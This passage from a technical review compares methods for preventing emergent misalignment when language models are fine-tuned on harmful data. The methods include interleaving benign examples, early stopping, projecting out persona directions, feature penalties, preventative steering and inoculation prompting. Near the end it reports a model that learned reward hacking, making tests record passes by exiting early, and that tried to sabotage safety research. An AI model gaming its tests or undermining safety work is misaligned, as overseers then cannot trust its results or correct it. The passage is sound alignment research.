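| Interleaving, random examples | 87% | 99% |
| Interleaving, selected and filtered | 94% | 102% |

Interleaving removed about as much broad misalignment as the KL penalty did, without impairing performance on the narrow task. It also didn't clearly harm performance on the benign tasks. With selected examples, the model learned redefined arithmetic as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning and scored 40.3% on the Faroese questions. With random examples, it scored 91.3% on the word problems.

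Most of this benefit came from adding any ordinary data, since random examples already gave an 87% reduction. Selecting the examples had a clearer advantage when more data was added. With 20% random examples, 28% of the medical model's answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 14% for selected examples. Using the original model's answers to random prompts instead gave 13%, so much of the incoherence probably came from the unfamiliar style of the WildGuardMix answers.

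The larger model was harder to protect with only 5% added data. Selected and filtered examples reduced its broad misalignment by 87% on average, random examples by 82%, and selected but unfiltered examples by 70%. Selecting by perplexity gap therefore worked better than random choice only after refusals were filtered out. After training on bad medical advice, 7.9% of the model's answers were still misaligned even with selection and filtering, though the rate fell to 1.2% with 20% added data. This fits the summary by Domingues and colleagues that regularization during training reduces emergent misalignment without removing it completely.

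Selection takes little compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 0.7 hours on one processor, compared with 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs, all of which could reuse the scores. The extra training data requires more resources than the selection.

As in the toy model, interleaving can succeed where a general penalty fails because it penalises only the persona. Adding examples about cooking or grammar raises the loss of a model that has become malicious in general, but not the loss of one that gives bad advice only about medicine.

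At 1%, the medical model still gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, with or without selection. By the same reasoning, this may be because the added examples favour the narrow solution too weakly for the model to reach it in one pass through the data.

Mixing worked for Kaczér and colleagues with 270 examples (5% of 5,400) but failed for Azarbal and colleagues with 300, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Variety is a more likely explanation, because mixing worked better when Azarbal and colleagues switched to a more diverse safety dataset. They also set a stricter standard, counting any answer that scored below 80 for alignment as misaligned, including mildly bad answers that Kaczér and colleagues would not have counted.

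A small experiment by Azarbal and colleagues supports the point about variety. They taught a 2-billion-parameter model to name a colour for each combination of a position and a trigger word, then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions. The model applied the reversal to every other category. Adding correct examples for one word from another category usually fixed that word and little else. With five words, the correction began to spread to categories not in the added data. Words for negative emotions, the closest in meaning to the reversed category, were the hardest to restore.

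The content of the added data matters too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares adding ordinary instructions, at 1% to 33% of the training data, with adding examples in which the model reports on itself. The self-reports generally reduced misalignment more, possibly because a malicious character would describe itself very differently from an aligned assistant and so would fit these examples especially poorly.

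All these tests use ordinary questions, as do the added data. A model could learn to behave well on such questions and badly elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of misalignment after diluting harmful data with harmless data.

### Stopping early and training slowly

Fine-tuning for less time also keeps a model near its starting point, and it needs no extra loss term or data. In the toy model, stopping early has the same effect as a weight penalty. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models fine-tuned on code learned most of the narrow task before misalignment became detectable, so a developer could stop training between those two points.

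The study saved checkpoints during 40 training steps and looked for the latest one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, this checkpoint retained at least 90% of the performance on the narrow task, and in the worst run it retained 75%.

The right moment to stop training varied widely. The last safe checkpoint came at step 8 in both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and at step 36 in one run of its base version. Two runs of Qwen3-235B that differed only in their random seed had their last safe checkpoints at steps 24 and 12. A developer therefore can't fix the stopping point in advance and has to test for misalignment during training.

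The definition of "safe" is also lenient. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly with 720 answers per model, and searching backwards for the latest checkpoint that passes favours checkpoints that passed by luck. Finding the checkpoint also required a second model trained on secure versions of the same code, which a customer who doesn't know their data are harmful would not have.

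Early stopping failed when the training data were closer to the test. None of the 12 models trained on reckless medical advice had a safe checkpoint that retained at least 90% of task performance. Early stopping was better at preserving truthfulness. The study analysed six medical models that became less truthful, and four of them had a checkpoint that avoided this loss and retained at least 90% of task performance.

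OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate checkpoints, so the study instead trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This simple change removed 76.5% of the misalignment and retained 97.7% of the narrow task, but the result comes from a single learning rate.

The slower run may also have just reached an earlier point in the same training process, since Zhang and colleagues found no learning-rate schedule that gave better alignment at the same training loss. This is consistent with the GPT-4o result if the score on the narrow task levels off while the loss is still falling. A lower learning rate would then help only by avoiding the last part of training, which adds misalignment but almost no skill at the task.

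### Projecting gradients and weight changes

Azarbal and colleagues also tested methods that restrict the direction of a change instead of its size. In gradient projection, they computed the gradient $g$ of the task loss and the gradient $a$ of the loss on the alignment data, and removed from $g$ the part that lies along $a$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

A small step along $-g'$ leaves the loss on the alignment data almost unchanged. In the toy model, the loss on unrelated prompts is flat at $p = 0$, so the projection would remove nothing from the first step. Once $p$ has grown a little, the projection would block any further change to it, and the dedicated skill would have to supply the rest of the output.

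Gradient projection did best in an experiment on sycophancy. A small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model also learned to agree with users, and then confirmed wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The alignment data contained only corrections of false claims about capitals. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to false claims, although the differences between methods were uncertain even with six training seeds. The KL penalty and preference optimization did better on harmful medical advice.

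*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even when the first updates are orthogonal to the directions that matter for alignment, the curvature of the loss bends later updates towards them. Projecting at every step partly addresses this, because each projection uses the current gradients. But it cancels only the first-order effect of each step, and the effects of curvature can add up over hundreds of steps. An optimizer such as Adam also rescales the gradient after the projection, so the actual step may not be orthogonal to $a$.

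Safe LoRA works on the weight change itself. It takes the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

and projects the LoRA update onto a subspace derived from $V$. A developer can do this after training has finished, which is convenient, but Azarbal and colleagues found that it performed worse than the other methods on medical advice and poorly on sycophancy. They suggest that $V$ captures properties such as refusing harmful requests, which sycophancy has little to do with.

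Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest a similar explanation for emergent misalignment. In the activations they measured, the direction from the base model to the assistant was almost perpendicular to the persona direction. If the same is true of the weights, a subspace built from the difference between the base model and the assistant would contain little information about the persona, and projecting onto it would not reliably remove the changes that strengthen the persona.

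## Experiments that block the persona inside the network during training

Three studies target the persona itself, whereas Safe LoRA relies on a general alignment subspace. Drake and Eberstadt and Nadaf delete the persona from the activations during training, and *BLOCK-EM* adds a penalty when training strengthens it. Broad misalignment fell by about two thirds or more in each study. The loss of performance on the narrow task varied much more, from slight to complete.

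### How projection works

Take the activations $h$ of one token at one layer, and a persona direction $v$ scaled to length 1. The dot product $h\cdot v$ gives the distance that $h$ extends along $v$, and projection subtracts exactly that much:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$. The next layer receives $h'$, which contains no information about how strong the persona was. To remove a subspace, the developer repeats this for each of several perpendicular directions. Removing four directions from a space with 5,120 leaves the other 5,116 unchanged.

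Persona-orthogonal fine-tuning projects out the component of the activations along the persona direction $v$ on every forward pass of training. That component then no longer affects the loss, so the gradient does not push earlier layers to increase it. Unlike a penalty, the projection has no strength to tune.

After training, the developer switches the projection off and tests the ordinary model. If it stayed on, it could suppress the persona as the model answers, and the test couldn't separate that effect from what the weights had learned. Suppression alone can have a considerable effect. When Nadaf projected the persona out of an already misaligned model only while it answered, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%.

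Switching the projection off also makes the test harder to pass. During training, the projection prevents writing along $v$ from lowering the loss, but a weight change that lowers the loss in another way can still push the activations along $v$ as a side effect. This shows only when the projection is off.

"Orthogonal fine-tuning" is also the name of an unrelated method that rotates a model's weight matrices, and it plays no part in these experiments.

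Casademunt and colleagues published the forerunner of these experiments, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the method uses interpretability tools, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find directions, which are projected out during fine-tuning but not during testing. They report that it cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The Mistral result is valuable because so much of the other evidence comes from Qwen models.

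### One direction and insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt simplified the method by using a single persona direction. They trained the 32-billion-parameter assistant model on insecure code with LoRA at rank 32, and projected the direction out in a band of late layers. A control run did the same with a random direction of matched norm. They sampled 800 answers per condition:

| Projection during training | Misaligned share of all answers |
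|---|---|
| None | 4.75% |
| Persona direction | 1.6% |
| Random direction | 4.4% |

The two projections produced about 13 and 35 misaligned answers, a difference too large to be explained by sampling. The difference also holds among coherent prose answers, at 2.0% and 5.1%. But each condition had only one training run, and ordinary LoRA training on these data averaged 3.4% misaligned answers over several runs. Compared with that average, the more effective projection removed about half of the misalignment instead of two thirds.

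Some misalignment remained, whereas a model trained on secure code had none. Under the toy model, a second harmful route would explain this. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the persona consists of several directions, which makes such a route likely.

They conclude that the model kept the narrow task, because 8.0% of its coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4% in the control run, which removed a random direction. That comparison is fair, but they also report 27.8% for training without any projection. If all three numbers came from the same test, removing a random direction reduced the rate of insecure code by more than 60% while leaving broad misalignment almost unchanged, which is hard to believe. The tests probably differed, in which case we don't know how much the projection weakened the narrow task compared with ordinary training.

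Using this direction is also difficult in practice because it came from models already misaligned by training on insecure code. A developer would first have to misalign a model with similar data, since directions from different datasets overlap so little.

### A subspace and bad financial advice

Nadaf avoided this difficulty by extracting a persona subspace from the untouched model. The subspace had up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Nadaf then used LoRA to train the 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, projecting out the subspace throughout training.

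Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0% across three training runs and 2,100 answers. When a random subspace of the same size was blocked instead, it was 27.5%. The model's average coherence rose from 86 to 96.

With the projection, misalignment was zero at every checkpoint, which shows that it never formed, rather than forming and being reversed late in training. It was also zero after training on extreme-sports advice, which produced 25.9% without the projection. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection.

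Nadaf also checked whether the projection worked by damaging the model's general habits as an assistant. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that separates the assistant character from other characters (cosine 0.57). Removing this overlap from the subspace before projecting left the misalignment rate at 0.0%.

The random control shows that projecting out four arbitrary directions is harmless, but not that the persona is special among directions the model uses heavily. On average, a random subspace of four directions contains less than a thousandth of the activations' squared length, while the persona subspace contains much more. Projecting out another subspace with an equally large share, perhaps one for writing style, would have tested whether the persona is special. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation.

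### The loss of the narrow task

Nadaf had required in advance that the model's rate of bad financial advice, the narrow behaviour it was trained on, change by no more than 5 percentage points. The rate fell from 90.2% of in-domain questions to zero.

This result follows partly from the scoring. An answer to a financial question counts as narrow behaviour if the judge rates its alignment below 50, and the broad rate uses the same scale with a cut-off of 30. The projection raised average alignment by 59 points, to about 93, and when nearly every answer scores that high, both rates must be close to zero. For the same reason, a model trained on good advice scored 100% under the projection, so that score does not show whether the projection harms useful learning.

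The zero is still informative, because Kaczér and colleagues also used one judge for both rates, and their models kept giving bad medical advice after interleaving had removed most of the broad misalignment. A model can evidently score badly inside a domain and well outside it, but Nadaf's model did not. We can't tell from the scores whether it had lost one habit or the ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf has a test of that ability but did not run it on this model.

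Nadaf's explanation, that reckless advice is itself part of the persona, is quite plausible given how the subspace was built. The system prompts contrasted a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" with a cautious and helpful one, and finance was one of the four domains they covered. The reckless finance prompts therefore almost described the training data. The projection may have blocked the narrow task directly, leaving nothing to generalize into broad misalignment.

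The model may instead have learned to give bad advice while the projection was on, and returned to caution when it was turned off. An ordinary assistant presumably starts on the cautious side of this contrast, so setting its position to zero moves it towards recklessness, much as preventative steering would. The test with the assistant direction removed is some evidence against this explanation, since much of the caution may lie along that direction. Scoring the financial answers with the projection still on would be a simple way to check.

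### Why the same projection fails on the weights

A developer might prefer to constrain the weight updates, which would leave the forward pass alone. Nadaf tried this with the same persona subspace. At every step, a filter removed the part of the gradient that would have made the trained matrices write into the subspace:

$$\nabla B \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,\nabla B.$$

Here $B$ is the LoRA matrix that determines which directions an update can write to, and the columns of $U$ are the persona directions from all three layers. These runs trained only the two kinds of matrix that write into the model's main stream of activations, so they had their own unfiltered control. The filter made no difference:

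| Gradient filter | Broad misalignment | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Persona directions removed | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Only persona directions kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that a matrix $W$ receives an input $x$ and training adds an update $\Delta W$. The amount written along the persona direction is

$$v\cdot(W + \Delta W)x = v\cdot Wx + v\cdot\Delta W x.$$

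The filter makes the last term zero. But $x$ comes from earlier layers, which training has also changed, so $v\cdot Wx$ can grow even though $W$ is frozen. The original weights can already produce the persona when given the right input, and updates elsewhere in the network can supply that input. Projection on the activations removes the whole sum.

The last row of the table supports this reading. An update restricted to the persona directions still produced some misalignment, so the direct route exists. But that update produced less than half as much misalignment as an unrestricted one, and the model learned the narrow task less well. Nadaf's attempts to edit the same directions out of the weights after training also failed.

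This makes a persona direction in the activations a poor guide to which weight changes a developer should forbid.

### The write core

If the persona directions are the wrong ones to block in the weights, a developer could look at where misaligned models' weights changed. Nadaf examined three models already trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found eight output directions that their weight changes had in common. Nadaf calls these the write core. In an ordinary fine-tune on harmful data, 17% of the update (measured by its squared size) fell within the core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance.

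Nadaf then repeated the gradient filter with the write core in place of the persona directions. The share of the update inside the core dropped to 0.08%, so the constraint clearly worked as intended. Its effect on behaviour was small:

| Directions blocked | Change in misalignment margin | In-character margin | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.31 | 22.6% |
| Write core | -0.54 | 3.50 | 20.9% |
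| Random, same number | -0.15 | 9.56 | Not judged |

Blocking the write core reduced the misalignment margin more than three times as much as blocking random directions did. But the result is borderline once Nadaf allows for similar questions giving similar answers ($p = 0.052$), and Nadaf did only one training run with this constraint. Judged misalignment fell by 1.7 percentage points, which is within sampling error for 700 answers per model and hardly more than it fell with the persona directions blocked.

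The side effect was much clearer. The in-character margin measures how readily the model would write villains' dialogue, explain malware or criticize secure code when asked, compared with refusing. The constraint reduced this margin by more than 60%, enough for a novelist or a security researcher to notice, while using random directions did not reduce it.

Even the small benefit is hard to interpret, because both margins compare text a bad character might write with more proper text. Anything that makes the model less likely to produce the bad character's text lowers both margins. Nadaf planned but did not run a weaker version of the constraint that could have shown whether the benefit remains without the drawback. The write core also requires several misaligned models before training can start, so it loses the main practical advantage of Nadaf's persona subspace.

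### A penalty on twenty features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, ICML 2026) leaves the activations in place and penalizes only their growth in harmful directions. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with a sparse autoencoder that breaks the activations at layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 of these features by testing what each one does. They first fine-tuned a model on wrong financial advice until it was misaligned, and compared it with the original on 44 general prompts. This gave them the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most. They then steered with each candidate in two ways:

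- To see whether the feature could induce misalignment, they pushed the original model in the direction the feature had moved during fine-tuning.
- To see whether it could repair misalignment, they pushed the misaligned model the opposite way.

In the final round, the group tested about 80 features. They increased the steering strength for each one until more than 10% of answers became incoherent, then compared the features at the strongest setting below that limit. The limit prevents a feature from ranking highly just because steering with it makes answers incoherent.

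The next fine-tune starts again from the original model, with a frozen copy running alongside it. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model under training, and $z_k^0$ its activity in the frozen copy on the same text. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0 - z_k)^2\right],$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The set $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ those that fall. Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 2.0 in the frozen copy. If training raises it to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25, and if training lowers it to 1.5, there is no penalty. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$.

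In the toy model, such a penalty costs the narrow task little, for the same reason as a KL penalty on unrelated prompts.

### What the penalty achieved

On financial advice, misalignment fell steadily as the penalty grew, from 40% without the penalty to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the highest strength. Across most of this range, the model still gave wrong financial advice about as often as before.

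Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided most of the incoherence by freezing the layers above layer 20. The penalty's gradient doesn't reach those layers, so they would otherwise train on the task alone and could partly bypass the penalty. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and coherence stayed near its normal level.

Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in models trained on six datasets that had not been used to choose the features: bad health, career, legal, educational and car advice, and code with vulnerabilities. Compared with training without the penalty, $\lambda = 13{,}000$ reduced misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and the models showed the narrow behaviour 4.14% less often. These averages are for one pass through the data, and longer training brought misalignment back.

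The transfer removes part of the practical difficulty with Drake and Eberstadt's direction. A developer needs one misaligned model to find the features, but apparently not one for each kind of harmful data. The transfer also suggests that different datasets rely more on a common mechanism than Drake and Eberstadt's low cosines imply. Both findings can be true if the 20 features span a subspace broad enough to include the parts that differ between datasets.

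A penalty on 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Like Nadaf's random subspace, this is a weak control, since most of the 131,000 features are probably inactive on any given text. A better control penalized the 20 features that had changed most during harmful fine-tuning, chosen without testing what they do. This reduced misalignment only partially, so the tests for inducing and repairing misalignment seem to identify something that size of change alone does not. Reassigning features at random between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also made the penalty less effective.

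The group repeated the whole procedure on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and again found large reductions in emergent misalignment. They report one variant with a 98% reduction, along with a 40% increase in the narrow behaviour. Because that variant was the best of several feature sets, the 93% figure is a safer guide to what a developer should expect.

In the group's comparisons, their penalty preserved more performance on the narrow task for a given reduction in misalignment than a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or preventative steering. They did not include interleaving, which Kaczér and colleagues used to achieve a similar reduction without a sparse autoencoder. The models and tests differ too much to rank the two methods, but interleaving is the simpler one to try first.

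### Comparing the three studies

The three studies agree that blocking a persona reduces broad misalignment and disagree about the price:

| | Drake and Eberstadt | Nadaf | *BLOCK-EM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Llama-3.1, 8 billion |
| What training blocks | One direction, deleted | Up to four directions at three layers, deleted | Growth of 20 features, penalized |
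| Source of the persona | Misaligned models | Untouched model | Original model and one misaligned model |
| Main training data | Insecure code | Risky financial advice | Six kinds of bad advice or code |
| Broad misalignment | 4.75% to 1.6% | 27.7% to 0.0% | Down 93% on average |
| Narrow task | 8.0%, against 10.4% in the control | 90.2% to 0% | Down 4% on average |

A difference in training data could explain why Drake and Eberstadt's model kept the narrow task and Nadaf's did not. A model can write insecure code without sounding malicious, while giving reckless advice is close to the persona itself. But *BLOCK-EM* used mostly bad advice and still preserved the narrow task, so harmful advice can be separated from broad misalignment in at least some models.

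The choice of directions is a more likely explanation. Nadaf's prompts described someone who gives reckless advice, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected features by their effect on general prompts. Blocking features chosen that way is less likely to interfere with the narrow task. The scoring also differs, since *BLOCK-EM* measures how wrong the financial advice is with a rubric independent of the general alignment score.

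The type of constraint could also matter, since Nadaf deletes the persona while *BLOCK-EM* only penalizes its growth. A penalty leaves each feature at its original level and allows small increases where they help with the task. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because models also learned the narrow task under strong penalties. Deleting the 20 *BLOCK-EM* features would show how much the type of constraint contributes.

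Nadaf treats Drake and Eberstadt's results as a replication, citing both their insecure-code experiment and their projection test on medical advice. However, Drake and Eberstadt did not test projection during training on harmful advice. In the medical test, they projected the direction out of a finished model, and their warning about such data comes from runs that steered away from the persona instead of projecting out its direction. Nadaf's finding of complete prevention therefore still needs to be replicated, preferably with a separate measure of the narrow task.

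How these methods affect harmless training matters more to a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data. *BLOCK-EM*'s six datasets don't show this effect because they all teach bad advice or vulnerable code. Nadaf did train on good advice, but used a score that the projection was bound to maximize. Kaczér and colleagues' tests with redefined arithmetic and Faroese would be a better check.

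## Experiments that supply the persona from outside during training

The opposite approach is to supply the persona during training, by adding either a vector to the activations or a sentence to the prompt, so that training shifts the weights less towards the persona. The developer removes the vector or sentence when training ends, ideally leaving a model that has not become malicious.

### Preventative steering

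Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed the first version, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). On every forward pass of training, the developer adds a multiple of a persona vector to the activations at one layer:

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \alpha\,v_l.$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the persona vector for that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. After training, the developer removes the vector and uses the model normally.

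Kaczér and colleagues tested this with their "evil" vector, which took less than an hour to compute on one processor. They added it at layer 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 while training on bad medical advice:

| $\alpha$ | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Coherent and acceptable, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 52.6% | 39.5% |
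| 2 | 2.5% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 41.9% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 29.7% | 67.5% |

The strength of 5 they chose for their main comparison almost eliminated broad misalignment, reducing it from 19.75% to 0.17%, but the rate of bad medical answers also fell, from 51.73% to 29.67%. Much of that loss was avoidable, since at a strength of 1, broad misalignment had already fallen by 87% and the model gave bad medical answers as often as before. Steering also compares well with the KL penalty on this dataset. When the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment to about 1.5%, it also eliminated almost a third of the bad medical answers, while steering at a strength of 1.5 achieved a similar reduction and eliminated about 4% of them.

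Even at a strength of 1, acceptable medical answers more than doubled (last column). This is a drawback, because it means the model was already learning the bad advice less thoroughly. As with the KL penalty, the misaligned share held up because fewer answers were incoherent.

How much of the narrow task survives depends heavily on the training data. These are the results at a strength of 5 for both model sizes, with narrow misalignment given as a share of its level without steering:

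| Training data | Broad misalignment, 7 billion | Narrow task kept, 7 billion | Broad misalignment, 32 billion | Narrow task kept, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% to 0.1% | 99% | 4.2% to 0.04% | 82% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% to 1.0% | 17% | 40.8% to 0.6% | 3% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% to 0.2% | 57% | 35.4% to 0.4% | 5% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% to 1.8% | 37% | 40.8% to 1.2% | 8% |

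Steering during training nearly removed broad misalignment on every dataset, but the model still learned most of the narrow task only on insecure code. The formula from Wichers and colleagues, in which training adds a trait only to the extent that outside support falls short of the trait's level in the data, suggests a reason. An evil persona readily gives bad advice, so the vector supplies much of what the advice datasets teach. It probably does little to make code insecure, so the model still has to learn to write security holes. If this is right, steering the model before fine-tuning should produce plenty of bad medical advice but little insecure code, which would be easy to check.

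The heavy losses in the larger model may be partly due to too much steering. Kaczér and colleagues reused the steering strength $\alpha$ they had chosen for the smaller model, and the same value may affect the two models differently.

Weak steering unexpectedly made the code model less coherent. At a strength of 1, 55% of the smaller model's answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with 19% without steering. Misalignment fell from 4.0% to 0.7% of all answers, a reduction of 82%, but among coherent answers it fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, a reduction of 68%. At a strength of 5, almost none of the answers were incoherent. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so the pattern may not repeat.

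Steering did not impair learning from harmless examples. The model learned redefined arithmetic about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its score on the Faroese questions rose from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs each. The Faroese score rose with every increase in steering strength, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting. There is no obvious reason a malice vector would help with Faroese, and a random vector of the same length might have done as well.

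### Why steering fails in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Kaczér and colleagues repeated their mathematical word-problem test with steering and with an inoculation prompt:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66% |
| With steering, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.00% |
| With steering, $\alpha = 5$ | 38.33% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 91.00% |

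These are averages over three runs. The steered runs varied widely, with standard deviations of about 10 points, but the drop in performance was far larger. Weak steering cancelled all the benefit of training, and strong steering left the model much worse than it was before training.

The likely cause is that in reinforcement learning, the steered model has to write a good answer itself before there is anything to reward. In ordinary fine-tuning, the dataset contains the right answer, and a steered model can learn from it even if it would never have written it. The reinforcement learning algorithm used here samples four attempts at each problem and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest, so if the vector spoils all four equally, there is nothing to reinforce. Rewards did collapse during the steered runs, and the model stopped producing correct answers.

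The word problems were harmless, so this experiment measures only the downsides of steering, not whether it would prevent misalignment that arises from reinforcement learning. But a company that offers both kinds of training could hardly turn on preventative steering for every customer.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting needs no access to the activations. The developer keeps the answers in the training examples unchanged but adds a prompt that requests or explains the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt after training.

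The idea is close to the educational control in the original insecure-code experiment. A legitimate request for vulnerable code already makes that code fairly probable, and making the assistant malicious would barely increase its probability.

A prompt can also elicit the malicious persona directly. During training, Kaczér and colleagues replaced the model's usual system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." This works more like preventative steering than like an innocent explanation, because the prompt supplies the persona and the weights don't have to change to produce it. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Tan and colleagues found that an educational explanation has much the same effect as a prompt that elicits the trait.

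Drake and Eberstadt used the first kind. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA at rank 32, and added text presenting the code as a legitimate security exercise that someone had requested:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment, assistant model | 4.75% | 0.0% |
| Broad misalignment, base model | 4.3% | 1.0% |
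| Insecure share of coherent code, assistant model | 27.8% | 9.7% |
| Coherent share of code, assistant model | 65% | 87% |

The assistant model's misaligned answers fell from about 38 in 800 to none. That drop is far too large to be a sampling accident, although each condition had only one training run. The activations also barely moved along the persona direction. On the standard questions, this is the best result any mitigation achieved in these experiments.

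They describe inoculation as selective because the model still wrote coherent code. But the model also wrote insecure code about a third as often, so inoculation prevented much of the narrow learning too. The prompt asks for exactly the behaviour in the data, so by Wichers and colleagues' formula the model should learn less of it for ordinary use. Fewer security holes are a benefit in practice, but the experiment can't show that the model replaced a broad solution with a narrow one, because it may have learned less of both.

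Kaczér and colleagues' results were more uneven. For the smaller model trained on bad medical advice, inoculation only halved broad misalignment, from 19.75% to 9.75%, and the model kept giving bad medical answers at the full rate. Averaged over their four harmful datasets, inoculation and steering compare as follows:

| Method | Model size | Reduction in broad misalignment | Narrow task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
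| Inoculation prompt | 7 billion | 42% | 93% |
| Inoculation prompt | 32 billion | 80% | 66% |
| Preventative steering | 7 billion | 97% | 53% |
| Preventative steering | 32 billion | 98% | 24% |

With each step down the table, the model shows less broad misalignment but also learns less of the narrow task. We would expect this from the toy model, in which outside support reduces the training pressure on the persona and the dedicated skill in the same proportion. The trade-off is specific to these two methods, since interleaving selected good examples removed 94% of the broad misalignment in the smaller model and left the narrow task intact.

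The prompt worked much better in the larger model, perhaps because larger models follow system prompts more faithfully. If a small model told to be evil remains fairly polite, the prompt supplies little of the persona, and the model has to learn the rest in training. Measuring how both models behave under the prompt before this training would test this explanation.

The prompt's wording also matters. On insecure code, the "evil" prompt cut broad misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model by 61% and kept 97% of the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt's educational prompt removed all measured broad misalignment in the same assistant model but kept only about a third of the narrow task. The two groups used different learning rates, templates and judges, so the exact numbers aren't comparable. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because a prompt that asks for insecure code supplies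 that behaviour itself, while a prompt that asks for evil mostly doesn't.

A company can't write a prompt that explains a flaw it hasn't found in its customers' data. A generic prompt like "You are an evil, malicious assistant" doesn't require knowing the flaw, and it didn't hurt results on redefined arithmetic or the Faroese questions. But in the smaller model, it left most of the broad misalignment in place.

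### Evidence on how the prompt works

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf again measured how strongly the first training step pushes the 14-billion-parameter model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions, this time with an inoculation prompt. The prompt weakened the push by slightly more than the difference between insecure code and the same code presented as educational. A scrambled version of the prompt, of the same length, had only about a tenth of the effect, so the prompt's meaning matters and the extra text alone accounts for little.

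Nadaf did not train the inoculated model to the end, and the first step may be a poor guide to the final result. In this same model, the educational code, despite its innocent explanation, produced no less misalignment than the insecure code once training was complete.

Grant and colleagues found that inoculation still works without any training pressure along the persona direction, which also suggests that an inoculation prompt does more than supply the persona. The model may be learning to behave badly only in the context the prompt describes. The rates above were measured on ordinary questions, and prompts that resemble the training context can bring back some of the misalignment.

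### Anthropic's use in reinforcement learning

Inoculation avoids the problem that steering has in reinforcement learning. In the word-problem experiment, accuracy with the inoculation prompt was 91.00%, practically the same as without it. A model can play a villain and still solve the problems, so there are correct attempts to reward.

The most realistic test comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first gave a model information about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. For example, a program can exit early in a way that the test software records as a pass. They then trained the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its own reinforcement learning. The model learned to reward hack and also became broadly misaligned. It even tried to sabotage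 safety research.

Changing a single line of the prompt to say that reward hacking was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model hacked the tests more than 99% of the time. This fits the explanation from intent, because exploiting a test suggests a dishonest character only when it goes against the developer's wishes. Anthropic reports that it has begun using inoculation prompts in training Claude.

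Inoculation suits this setting better than it suits a customer's dataset, because the developer knows roughly which bad behaviour to expect, writes the prompt itself, and does not want to preserve the cheating. Repairing the tests would still be better, and inoculation is most useful as a safeguard against flaws nobody has found.

### Steering away from the persona

If adding the persona during training weakens it afterwards, subtracting it should do the reverse. Drake and Eberstadt ran this experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, using full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from the activations throughout training, and trained three models in each condition:

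| Steering during training | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% on average |
| Away from the persona | 49.7% on average |
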